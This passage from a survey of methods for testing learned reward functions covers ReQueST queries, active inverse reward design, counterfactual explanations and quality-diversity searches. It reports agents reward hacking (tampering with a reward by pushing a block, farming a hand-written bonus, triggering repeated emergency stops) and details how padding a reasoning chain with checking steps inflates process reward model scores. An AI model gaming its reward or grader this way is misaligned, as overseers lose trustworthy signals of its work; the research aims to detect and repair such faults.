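In the trolley problem, suppose one network has learned to count the people harmed and another to forbid active harm. $J_u$ is 0 in everyday traffic, where they agree. They disagree when the train is heading for the larger of two groups. If both are certain, their average prediction is 50–50 and $J_u$ is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the highest value two networks can reach. The search therefore moves towards this scene, which ordinary data lack, and a single label there can show which reward is wrong. A scene that both networks rate 50–50 scores 0, because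 neither prediction differs from the average.

Disagreement can't expose an error that all the networks share. If every network in the house example lacks the vase term, they agree about the display room and $J_u$ ignores it. The second function can still find it, because it looks for the highest predicted reward:

$$J_+(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat R(s,a,s').$$

The route through the display room has the highest learned return, 8, so this search would show the person a robot breaking a vase. The search is meant to find reward hacking before an agent does.

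The third function, $J_-(\tau)=-J_+(\tau)$, selects behaviour with the lowest predicted reward. This lets the person check whether the learned reward correctly identifies danger, and it adds unsafe examples that would otherwise be rare in the data. It could also reveal good behaviour that scores far too low.

The last function looks for trajectories unlike those in the labelled set $\mathcal D$, whatever their predicted reward:

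$$J_n(\tau)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|}\sum_{s\in\tau,\,s'\in\tau'}e^{-\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert},$$

where $f$ is the compression network. An identical pair of states contributes −1 and a very different pair almost 0. This helps most in the early rounds, when the networks have seen so little that their disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know. Novelty search over policies, a related idea, looks for new ways of acting instead of single trajectories to label.

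A search with complete freedom might produce an image that shows nothing recognisable. ReQueST therefore adds a term for plausibility:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big].$$

With a high $\lambda$ the search stays close to what is possible according to the model, and with $\lambda=0$ the model's predictions don't constrain it. If the door was locked whenever the robot collected data, a high $\lambda$ keeps the search out of the display room. With $\lambda=0$ the search can put the robot there, but it can also put the robot halfway through a wall.

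### Digits, a trap and a racing game

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains, replacing human labellers with programs that used the true labels or reward. The two baselines could get labels only for behaviour from the training environment. One generated that behaviour by following the current learned reward, and the other by acting at random.

The first domain was handwritten digit recognition. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baseline, but largely because of the set-up. Its image model had been trained on all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate a 3 for a person to label, while the baseline could not.

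The second was a square with a goal region and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal, and rarely went near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The baselines' rewards detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time by this measure and never completed the task.

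Reward hacking also appeared in this domain, and ReQueST corrected it. The demonstrations contained neutral steps near the start and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The first learned reward extrapolated this trend, giving even higher values to positions beyond the goal. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal, the low-reward queries inside the trap, and the disagreement queries along the edges of both.

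The third domain was Car Racing, a video game seen from above, in which the true reward favours driving on new stretches of road and penalises leaving the road. ReQueST beat both baselines even though the training and test tracks came from the same distribution. The baselines' clips were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road, so the rewards learned from them distinguished good driving from bad less well.

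ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse, when Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation rewards in the training environment. If the agent will stay in its training environment, labels for real behaviour are more useful than labels for composed behaviour. The case for ReQueST, like the case for wider testing in general, therefore depends on how likely the agent is to face situations it didn't see in training.

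Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with a baseline that draws random trajectories from the same generative model, which helps show how much the acquisition functions contribute. ReQueST was clearly better in Car Racing, but in the other two domains it mainly learned faster. In simple domains, then, much of the benefit came simply from being able to ask about things outside the training environment.

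They also removed the functions one at a time:

- In the digit task, which used only disagreement and novelty, removing disagreement made the results worse. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped later, because the "novel" images kept showing much the same digits.
- In navigation, only the removal of disagreement hurt.
- In Car Racing, removing the search for low reward hurt most, since it supplied the rare examples of a car leaving the road.

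No function was the most useful everywhere. A tester who can use only some of them should consider what the existing labels lack. The search for low reward is a good first choice if the labels include hardly any accidents. If an agent is about to optimise the reward hard, the search for high reward is more urgent.

### When unrealistic queries help

The best value of $\lambda$ also varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits, $\lambda=0$ worked in navigation, and requiring every query to follow the model's predictions exactly worked best in Car Racing.

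The navigation result was close to inevitable. Each query was a single step from the starting corner, and a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's width, so only an unrealistic query could reach the trap. This kind of unrealistic query is worth allowing because, although the jump was impossible, the trap was a real place and the label depended only on where the agent ended up. A longer realistic query might also have reached the trap, but Reddy and colleagues chose the set-up as a check in which $\lambda=0$ ought to perform best.

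In Car Racing, the training and test tracks were alike, so the agent had little to gain from labels for unrealistic scenes it would never meet. With $\lambda=0$, the search for novelty led to the white void at the edge of the map. At first, Reddy and colleagues also let the search choose the starting image, but the results were incomprehensible even with a high $\lambda$, so they began each query from a real image instead.

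Reddy and colleagues add that people find such queries hard to interpret. That is plausible, but it can't explain this result, because programs did the labelling. The programs' labels may also have been unreliable. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that a reward written for the real game can't reliably label imagined scenes, because those scenes don't correspond to states of the game. They therefore used human labellers in their own experiments.

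It is sensible to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it only as far as the expected change requires. For the house, adding an unlocked door to the model and keeping the rest realistic would be better still. Whether people can judge very strange behaviour at all is a separate question.

### Human labellers in three dimensions

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid human contractors. An agent had to eat three apples in a small arena, and one apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another, ordinary learning agents read their reward from the distance between two blocks, so they could tamper with the reward by pushing a block.

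Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Labelling took ten hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near an edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Rahtz and colleagues then composed 200 more by searching for high and low predicted reward. They did not use the functions for disagreement and novelty.

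In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training, all of which contractors made by mistake. An agent that acted at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes. In the arena with blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with its reward, and only ReQueST could do the task.

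Removing every recording that contained an unsafe act, and collecting new labels, made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety. So people may not need to demonstrate an accident to train a reward function that discourages it, as long as they can show states close to one. Some tasks have no such states, and Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where the grip is either safe or already lost.

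The agent did much better with curves than with the three labels from the original experiments. With those labels it barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, whereas the curves provided information in every frame. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves, so more labelling would probably not have helped the agent eat the third apple.

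The imagined clips were a weaker point because apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening. That is also the value for looking at a blank wall, so a blurred fall could count as harmless. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor image quality caused most of the reward model's mistakes.

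The curves reward being near an apple, so an agent could do well by standing next to one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes exploited this by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away to collect the bonus, and repeating the process. The search for high reward could not have found this behaviour because it optimised only the learned part of the reward. A tester should search the complete reward that the agent will receive.

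The study shows that people can supply enough data for a fairly simple 3D task. It provides less evidence about the value of composed clips, because none of the comparison agents trained on random clips alone. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the settings of their reward models by testing agents in the real arena, since error on held-out curves predicted performance poorly. Someone who can't risk a test in the real environment couldn't do this.

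### Quicker ways to get unusual clips

Composing clips is slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reran ReQueST on Car Racing, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate. The reward that combined the highest return with the fewest steps on grass required 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting plus the labelling. As an alternative, they had a person drive in the learned simulator for five minutes, sometimes properly and sometimes making deliberate mistakes, and cut the clips from that.

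The driver's clips scored 25.6 on a measure of diversity, against 14.4 for ReQueST. The resulting agent earned a somewhat higher return, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and it spent about as much time on the grass.

This saves a lot of time, but it brings back the problem that composed behaviour was supposed to solve, because people only drive into trouble they can think of. ReQueST reached a few kinds of scene that the driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise, but for someone testing a reward, rare situations are the main reason to run the search. They also make a better suggestion, which is to let a person play first and then add a few rounds of optimisation to cover what the person left out.

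Another way is to reuse trajectories that the planner has already simulated. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, use a planner that samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best and samples again around those. They save trajectories from every stage and ask people to compare pairs of them. The early stages produce mediocre trajectories and the later ones produce trajectories that the current reward rates highly, so a person can correct a bad reward quickly. Generating the trajectories requires no extra computation, and people give one answer per pair instead of labelling every step. But the planner is not designed to search for unsafe behaviour, so a tester who needs examples of accidents would have to add a search for trajectories with low reward.

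Errors in labelling those accidents are especially harmful. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers in their data. Their most robust method, which also asks people whether each clip is safe, performed well when 60% of the answers about two safe clips were random. When the errors affected pairs with at least one unsafe clip, the method tolerated error rates of up to 10% to some extent and failed above 15%, so it makes sense to have a second person check the labels on unsafe clips first.

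### Asking which reward is better

*Active Inverse Reward Design* asks people to choose between reward functions instead of labelling behaviour. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Inverse reward design learns only from the designer's final choice, which shows what is best in training but very little about how the other options compare.

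In the paper's example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, penalties for price and stops are enough for the assistant to choose the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The method then offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards. With the first, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference.

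The method chooses the query $Q$, a small set of rewards, whose answer $w$ should reveal the most about the true reward $r^*$, given the earlier answers $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathrm{MI}=H[w\mid Q,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{r^*}\,H[w\mid Q,r^*].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the answer is hard to predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known, so the method doesn't waste questions on options that Alice would choose between at random.

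ReQueST's disagreement function follows the same principle. For any set of networks,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p)=H[p]-\frac1m\sum_i H[p_i],$$

so if each network stands for one possible true reward, $J_u$ is the information that a label is expected to provide, averaged over the steps of the trajectory.

In simulations with flights and a small grid, having the designer choose between a few rewards at a time led to lower regret in new environments than inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. Adding options to a question one by one, based on how informative they were, worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries. In a second type of question, the designer sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. Each answer gives more information but takes more computation, and a later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*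 (2023), left this type out for performance reasons.

In one experiment, the true reward contained interactions between features. A version of the method that wrongly modelled the reward as a simple weighted sum had almost no uncertainty left about it, but still had high regret in new environments. Low uncertainty about a reward is reassuring only if the true reward is among the possibilities considered.

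Questions about rewards have two practical advantages over questions about trajectories. There are usually far fewer rewards to search through, and the behaviours the person sees tend to make sense because each is optimal for some reward. But the method can't learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as the vase behind the locked door, unless the tester also changes the environment. ReQueST can ask about the vase if its model can represent a broken one and $\lambda$ is low enough. The experiments with reward questions used simulated people, as ReQueST's first experiments did, so we don't yet know how reliably designers would answer.

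### Explaining a score with a second trajectory

A person can also look for errors in a learned reward by checking the scores it gives. A single score is hard to interpret, so *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents two. A *counterfactual trajectory explanation* pairs part of a trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state but continues differently, and gives the average reward of each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2, which suggests that the reward penalises swerving.

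There are many possible alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues rate each pair on six criteria:

| Criterion | What makes a pair better |
|---|---|
| Validity | The two scores differ a lot |
| Proximity | The two trajectories are otherwise similar |
| Diversity | The pair differs from earlier ones |
| State importance | The trajectories split where the agent strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | The alternative scores high, so a trained agent might choose it |
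| Sparsity | Both trajectories are short |

One algorithm searches a tree of possible continuations from every state of the original trajectory. Another requires less computation because it makes only a few deviations and then lets the trained agent continue.

To test the explanations, Wehner and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building and fights the fire. They then trained a neural network on 800 explanations and tested how well it predicted the reward's scores for new trajectories. Explanations from the tree search worked best and random ones much worse, and validity was the most useful criterion. But the correlation between predicted and actual scores was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained no more than 36% of the variation in the scores. The network stood in for a human tester. Nobody in the study used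 the explanations to look for faults, so their value to a person is unknown.

Rahtz and colleagues give a practical example of the idea. Their agent had turned away from an apple in plain view. Among the other paths its planner had evaluated, they found one that led to the apple, but the reward model had not given it a high reward. The planner had therefore found the right behaviour, and the fault was in the reward model.

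*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, proposes a loop in which a person studies such pairs, notices a fault and gives new feedback to correct it. *PRIMT* (2025) puts counterfactuals into the training data. It uses large pretrained models to edit a few steps of a preferred trajectory so that the preference changes. The reward function is then trained to score the original higher than the edited version at the edited steps and to treat the unchanged parts alike.

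In the house with the door open, it would be revealing to compare a trip through the display room with one through the corridor. The display room trip scores higher even though the robot breaks the vase, so the owner would quickly suspect a missing penalty. The method is less suited to finding a loophole that the agent has not discovered yet. Every pair starts from a state the trained agent has visited, and the tree search discards any action the agent would choose 0.3% of the time or less. If the robot has learned to take the corridor, the search may never include opening the display room door, and the tester would have to start a comparison inside the room.

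## Searching for a wide range of different behaviours

ReQueST's search for high predicted reward would find the route through the display room. If the tester ran it again, it would probably find much the same route. A learned reward can have many faults, so a tester also needs searches that look for other faults after finding one.

### Why a search for the worst case keeps finding the same one

Suppose the learned reward in the house lacks the vase term and also wrongly gives 5 for standing still. The tester knows the true reward and searches for the behaviour with the largest gap between learned and true return. Breaking the vase has a gap of 8 and standing still has a gap of 5, so a good optimiser will always return a route through the display room that breaks the vase, perhaps with a slightly different path around the furniture. The tester won't find the error in the reward for standing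 still until somebody adds the vase term.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, describe this problem at the games company Electronic Arts. They trained a simulated forward to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26, hoping to find the goalkeeper's weaknesses. Twenty runs with different random seeds produced only two ways of scoring. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left and eleven with a backhand from the right. A new seed changes where the search starts, but the same strategies still receive the highest reward.

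A *quality-diversity search* keeps the best example it finds of each kind of behaviour, rather than only the best one overall. It sorts behaviours into kinds by a *behaviour descriptor*, a small set of measured features such as the number of steps a robot takes or where it stops.

### Novelty search

Quality-diversity methods grew out of *novelty search*, which rewards only difference. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used it to train small neural networks that steer a robot. The algorithm works as follows:

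1. Choose a behaviour descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours.
2. Run a population of random policies and record what each one does.
3. Score each policy by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours so far.
4. Store any policy whose score exceeds a threshold in a permanent archive.
5. Copy the highest-scoring policies with small random changes, called *mutations*, and return to step 3.

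The score in step 3 is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ in the current population and the archive:

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

For example, suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres down a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 10 metres is 7 and 8 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 7.5.

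Lehman and Stanley tested the idea in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. An ordinary search, which rewarded robots for ending near the goal, got stuck in the dead ends. In the harder maze it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while random selection succeeded in 4. Novelty search used only the robot's final position as its descriptor and ignored the goal, yet it succeeded in 39 runs.

Novelty search does not use the learned reward, so it does not avoid behaviour with low reward. This can help a tester find loopholes that are as hard to reach as the end of DERAIL's Branching task. The tester can also collect behaviours once and score them with several candidate rewards.

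However, a behaviour can be new without being interesting. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could always do something new by wandering to another empty spot outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the ordinary search in 2, which was not a significant difference.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combine variety with a measure of quality. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible descriptor values into a grid of *cells* and looks for the best example in each. It begins with a batch of random candidates and then repeats four steps:

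1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its occupant, the *elite*, with a mutation.
2. Run the copy, then measure its quality and its descriptor.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
4. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy is better than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

The search compares each candidate only with others in its own cell, so a severe fault in one cell can't displace a milder fault in another. Mutating the elite from one cell can also produce the best example so far in a distant cell.

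A test of a learned reward can use the learned return minus the true return as the quality. In the house with two faults, the descriptor could be the number of steps, with cells for 0, 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6 steps. Standing still fills the first cell with a gap of 5, and the trip through the display room fills the second with a gap of 8, so the tester sees both faults. Slower walks through the display room, which also have a gap of 8, would probably fill the last two cells. The four full cells would then show only two different faults, so somebody still has to look at the examples.

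An empty cell means either that no behaviour fits it or that the search failed to find one that does. Mouret and Clune also point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the tester can choose a cell directly, because the tester can then work through all of them. Usually the tester can't do this. For example, nobody knows in advance which settings of a neural network will make a robot stop in a particular corner.

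### Diverse faults in trained policies

Most tests of this kind have looked for faults in a policy, not in a reward. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) kept a trained policy fixed and searched for starting situations in which it fails. A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance, so they used the policy's total reward as the measure of quality and looked for the situations where it was lowest.

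They compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz, an existing tool that mutates starting situations and favours those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method ran ten times per environment, with 5,000 tests per run. The policies had to steer a two-legged robot over obstacles, land a spacecraft and drive a taxi around a grid. The table gives the number of faults relative to random testing.

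| Environment | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in every environment. But this comparison is based on the total number of faults, so a thousand similar crashes count as a thousand faults. To measure variety, Mazouni and colleagues divided the descriptor space into a 50-by-50 grid and counted the cells with at least one fault. By this measure, MAP-Elites and novelty search clearly beat random testing only in Lunar Lander, where they filled 189% and 138% more cells.

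Even there, the final states of the failures were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. The descriptor recorded where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the searches found many different landings, but that the craft then slid into the same edge of the terrain. Whether that counts as many faults or one depends on what the engineer wants to repair. Their conclusion that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults therefore rests mainly on one environment and one way of measuring variety.

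The choice of descriptor also affected the number of faults found. Across four pairs of descriptors in Bipedal Walker, novelty search found anywhere from 90% more faults than random testing to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites found more than random testing with every pair, although its lead fell to 11.5% with one of them, so it is the safer choice for a tester who is unsure which features matter.

Two related applications are closer to testing a learned reward. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested robots that infer a person's goal from their movements and then help. They varied both the environment and the simulated person's actions, and MAP-Elites searched the possible scenarios more effectively than random simulation or ordinary optimisation. Some of the failures it found confirmed earlier theory,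 and others were unexpected.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies MAP-Elites to TiZero, a trained policy for simulated football. Quality is measured by how much better a reference policy would do than TiZero in the same situation, and the descriptor includes the position of the ball. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that the search found varied situations in which weaker policies outperformed TiZero. Reference policies are useful here because nobody can compute the optimal policy for a whole football match. If any reference policy does better than TiZero, TiZero has made a mistake.

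### Ruling out what the search has already found

The method that Fuchs and colleagues developed for the hockey game needs no grid. It trains one agent after another and gives no reward for strategies that resemble an earlier agent's. They describe a strategy $z$ by the type of shot and the position of the puck, and count it as new if, for every earlier strategy $z'$,

$$z_{\text{type}}\neq z'_{\text{type}}\quad\text{or}\quad \lVert z_{\text{position}}-z'_{\text{position}}\rVert>2\text{ m}.$$

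When an agent stops improving, it plays until it has scored 100 goals. Its average shot position and most common type of shot then go on a list of strategies that earn later agents no reward. Strategies that score in fewer than 10% of attempts do not go on the list, because the search may have got stuck.

The first ten agents in a run of 30 all passed this threshold, but only three of the last eleven did. The run took 48 hours on one computer. When Fuchs and colleagues showed the development team the results of their first run, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The agents had played an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. This is good evidence that the method finds real problems, though it does not show how many it missed.

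In the house with two faults, the learned returns are 8 for the display room, 6 for the corridor, 5 for standing still and 4 for the long way round. The first agent would break the vase, the second would take the corridor, which is a good route, and the third would stand still. Three runs would show the tester both faults, but someone would still have to separate them from the intended behaviour, as the hockey developers did.

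Running the search again can't confirm that a repair has removed an exploit, because the exploit may be absent from the new run by chance. Two runs of the hockey search with different seeds found mostly similar strategies, but each also found some that the other missed. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that a person try the old exploit again by hand. For a learned reward, the equivalent is to save every bad trajectory and score it again after the repair.

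### Padding a chain of reasoning

The same approach works on text. A *process reward model* scores each step of a language model's reasoning, and a rule such as the mean or the minimum combines the step scores into one. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for edits that make a correct solution wrong but still raise its score.

They used five types of edit:

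- adding a confident conclusion without justification
- inserting plausible checking steps around a wrong answer
- wrapping a wrong answer in formal mathematical language
- changing the final number to a nearby wrong one
- repeating the wrong answer.

Each edit type had five magnitudes, such as the number of checking steps, which gave a grid of 25 cells. For each solution, the search tried one edit of every type and then 40 mutations, which changed the type or moved the magnitude one level up or down. An edit counted as an exploit only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one and raised the score, which excludes edits that merely improve a correct solution. The gain is the rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

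The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics. On 107 correct solutions to grade-school word problems, the search found 44 exploits, with a maximum gain of 0.294, when the model's step scores were averaged, but only one when the lowest step score was used instead.

Most of the strongest exploits inserted checking steps, and simple algebra explains why they work. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and an attacker appends $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$. The new mean is the total score divided by the new number of steps, so the change is

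$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar u}{k+m}-\bar r=\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

The mean therefore rises whenever the added steps score above the existing average. The new minimum is $\min(r_{\min},u_{\min})$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest score among the old steps and $u_{\min}$ is the lowest among the new ones. It can't be higher than $r_{\min}$, because the lowest-scoring old step is still included.

A correct solution might have three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8. The attacker makes the final answer wrong, and the last step's score falls to 0.3. The mean drops to 0.67, as it should. Then the attacker adds three harmless checking steps that score 0.95 each. The mean rises to 0.81, so the wrong solution now scores higher than the correct one, although its minimum step score is still 0.3.

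The minimum only protects against added steps. An attacker can still rewrite the lowest-scoring step, and a model that confidently gives every wrong step a high score will fail under either rule. On a harder set of problems, MATH-500, Shihab and Afrin found 41 exploits with the mean and 19 with the minimum. The largest gains were 0.232 and 0.020 respectively, so the minimum reduced the size of the exploits more than their number.

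### A control for deceptive wording

The added steps worked even without false verification of the answer, which had at first seemed to explain their success. Shihab and Afrin tested five plainer edits, all of which also added 2 to the last number to make the answer wrong. Two added padding, such as filler or a restatement of the goal, without any deceptive argument. The other three damaged the solution by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping two numbers in a calculation. The search found 47 exploits, all of them with padding. A developer who trained the model to recognise false verification could therefore leave the real weakness in place.

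The number of exploits can be misleading too. The search found 645 exploits with the mean and 675 with the minimum in a second process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, and every cell of the grid contained at least one. But the largest gain with the mean was 0.005, too small to matter in most uses. With the Qwen model, about 17% of the problems had an exploit, but only about 4% had one with a gain above 0.1. A tester should therefore decide the smallest gain that matters before counting exploits.

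When Shihab and Afrin tried to test a third model, every change in score came out as zero. They excluded the result because the zeros were caused by a fault in the program that read the scores. Before trusting a clean result, a tester should check that the program gives different scores to solutions known to be good and bad.

### Repair, and a comparison with simpler searches

Shihab and Afrin then used the exploits to repair the Qwen model. They split the problems in half, searched one half for exploits and fine-tuned the model to score the correct originals higher than the edited versions. Part of the training objective kept the model's scores on ordinary solutions close to their original values. They then searched the other half for exploits in the repaired model.

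Before the repair, 8 of the 54 held-out problems had an exploit. Afterwards, 2 to 4 did, depending on the training seed. The largest gain from an exploit fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its earlier size. The repaired model was also better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones (its AUC rose from 0.884 to at least 0.915). But it gave higher scores to both correct and corrupted solutions, so its scores became a worse guide to whether a single solution was right. Anyone who accepts all solutions above a fixed score would need to reset the threshold.

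The variety of the MAP-Elites archive did not contribute to this success. Fine-tuning on exploits from a random search, an exhaustive search of the grid or a selection of only the strongest attacks left 2 of 54 problems with an exploit. Further training without exploits changed nothing. All 20 exploits in the archive used for the repair came from the same type of edit, inserting checking steps, so the archive had little variety and the experiment can't show whether the repair would help against other types of edit.

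MAP-Elites was no better at finding exploits either. With 45 tries per held-out problem, the methods compared as follows:

| Search | Cells with an exploit | Average best gain per problem |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random | 40% | 0.022 |
| Exhaustive | 48% | 0.024 |
| Single objective | 18% | 0.009 |

The search for a single worst case did badly, but the two simplest ways of covering the grid did at least as well as MAP-Elites. This fits Mouret and Clune's warning, since the tester here chooses the type and magnitude of an edit directly, and 45 tries are enough to cover all 25 cells. MAP-Elites becomes worthwhile when there are too many combinations to try, or when a behaviour has to be run to find out which cell it belongs to. In a small test, it makes more sense to try every cell and use the time saved to invent more types of edit.

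### The designer chooses the descriptors

A quality-diversity search looks for variety only in the features somebody chose to measure. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) points out that engineers usually design these features by hand, so the engineers' biases limit the search. The tester's expectations therefore still influence a search that was supposed to get around them.

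Suppose the only descriptor in the house example is whether the robot reaches the goal. Breaking the vase and stopping short of the goal then falls in the same cell as standing still. It has a gap of at least 8, so it replaces standing still, which has a gap of 5, and the tester never sees the second fault. Recording whether the vase is broken would separate the two behaviours, but a tester who thinks to record that already suspects a fault involving the vase. Counting steps separates them even if the tester suspects nothing. General features such as duration, position and speed are therefore a good start, and the tester can add features for suspected faults later.

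A descriptor used by Fuchs and colleagues failed in a way that nobody anticipated. It recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, but one agent learned to score without shooting. The program did not record this strategy, so it could not rule it out for later agents. In another case, an agent shot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn reward for shooting from those positions. In the worst case, the average could lie between two exploits, and the program would rule out neither.

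If the program flagged behaviours that don't fit the descriptor and someone looked at each one, that would catch the first problem. Repeating the search with another descriptor helps with some of the others, and the Bipedal Walker results show how much the choice can matter. But a grid still misses whatever its designer left out. In Shihab and Afrin's test, two edits in the same cell can have quite different meanings, and new types of edit have no cell. Shihab and Afrin also prove that even a nearly full grid puts no limit on the worst error in the remaining cells.

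### When the search exploits its own objective

A search agent maximises whatever reward the tester gives it, so the test can suffer from reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to cause collisions with a mobile robot, to find flaws in the robot's safety system. A collision scored between 100 and 200. At any other time step when the robot was moving, the worker scored up to 1, with higher scores for being closer to the robot. The agent's reward was the sum of these scores.

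The worker often learned to trigger repeated emergency stops instead of causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot to make it stop, stepped back so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out. Many moments of medium risk added up to a good score, and a collision would have ended the episode. Stopping the simulation when the worker stayed too close for too long reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

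Huck and colleagues then rewarded the agent only once, at the end of the episode, based on the highest risk during it. They saw no further reward hacking, and the simulations took 19% to 61% less time. The agent caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons with this reward, compared with 19 with the summed reward.

The improved agent did not find many more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. Across nine set-ups, the agent found more types than random behaviour in four, the same number in four and fewer in one. Fixing the objective stopped the agent from collecting easy points, but still gave it little incentive to look for new types of collision.

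A search for errors in a learned reward can go wrong if it adds up the gap between learned and true reward over a whole trajectory. If the learned reward gives 2 extra points on every step, standing still for ten steps produces a total gap of 20. The search will rank this above breaking a vase, which produces a gap of 8, and will extend the wait for as long as the episode allows. Searching for the largest gap in any single step would find the broken vase, but it would give little weight to the extra points, which can stop a robot from ever reaching its goal. It is best to run both searches, with a fixed episode length for the first.

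### Diverse behaviour from an uncertain reward

Some methods also produce varied behaviour, but for a different purpose. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on a whole distribution $\rho$ of possible rewards. The policy $\pi$ produces $n$ answers $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, and for each possible reward only the best answer counts:

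$$\mathcal J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_{i}R(Y_i)\Big].$$

If several rewards are equally likely and each accepts a different single answer, the best policy gives each of those answers equally often. In one experiment, a language model trained this way gave answers of four different lengths to mathematics problems without losing overall accuracy.

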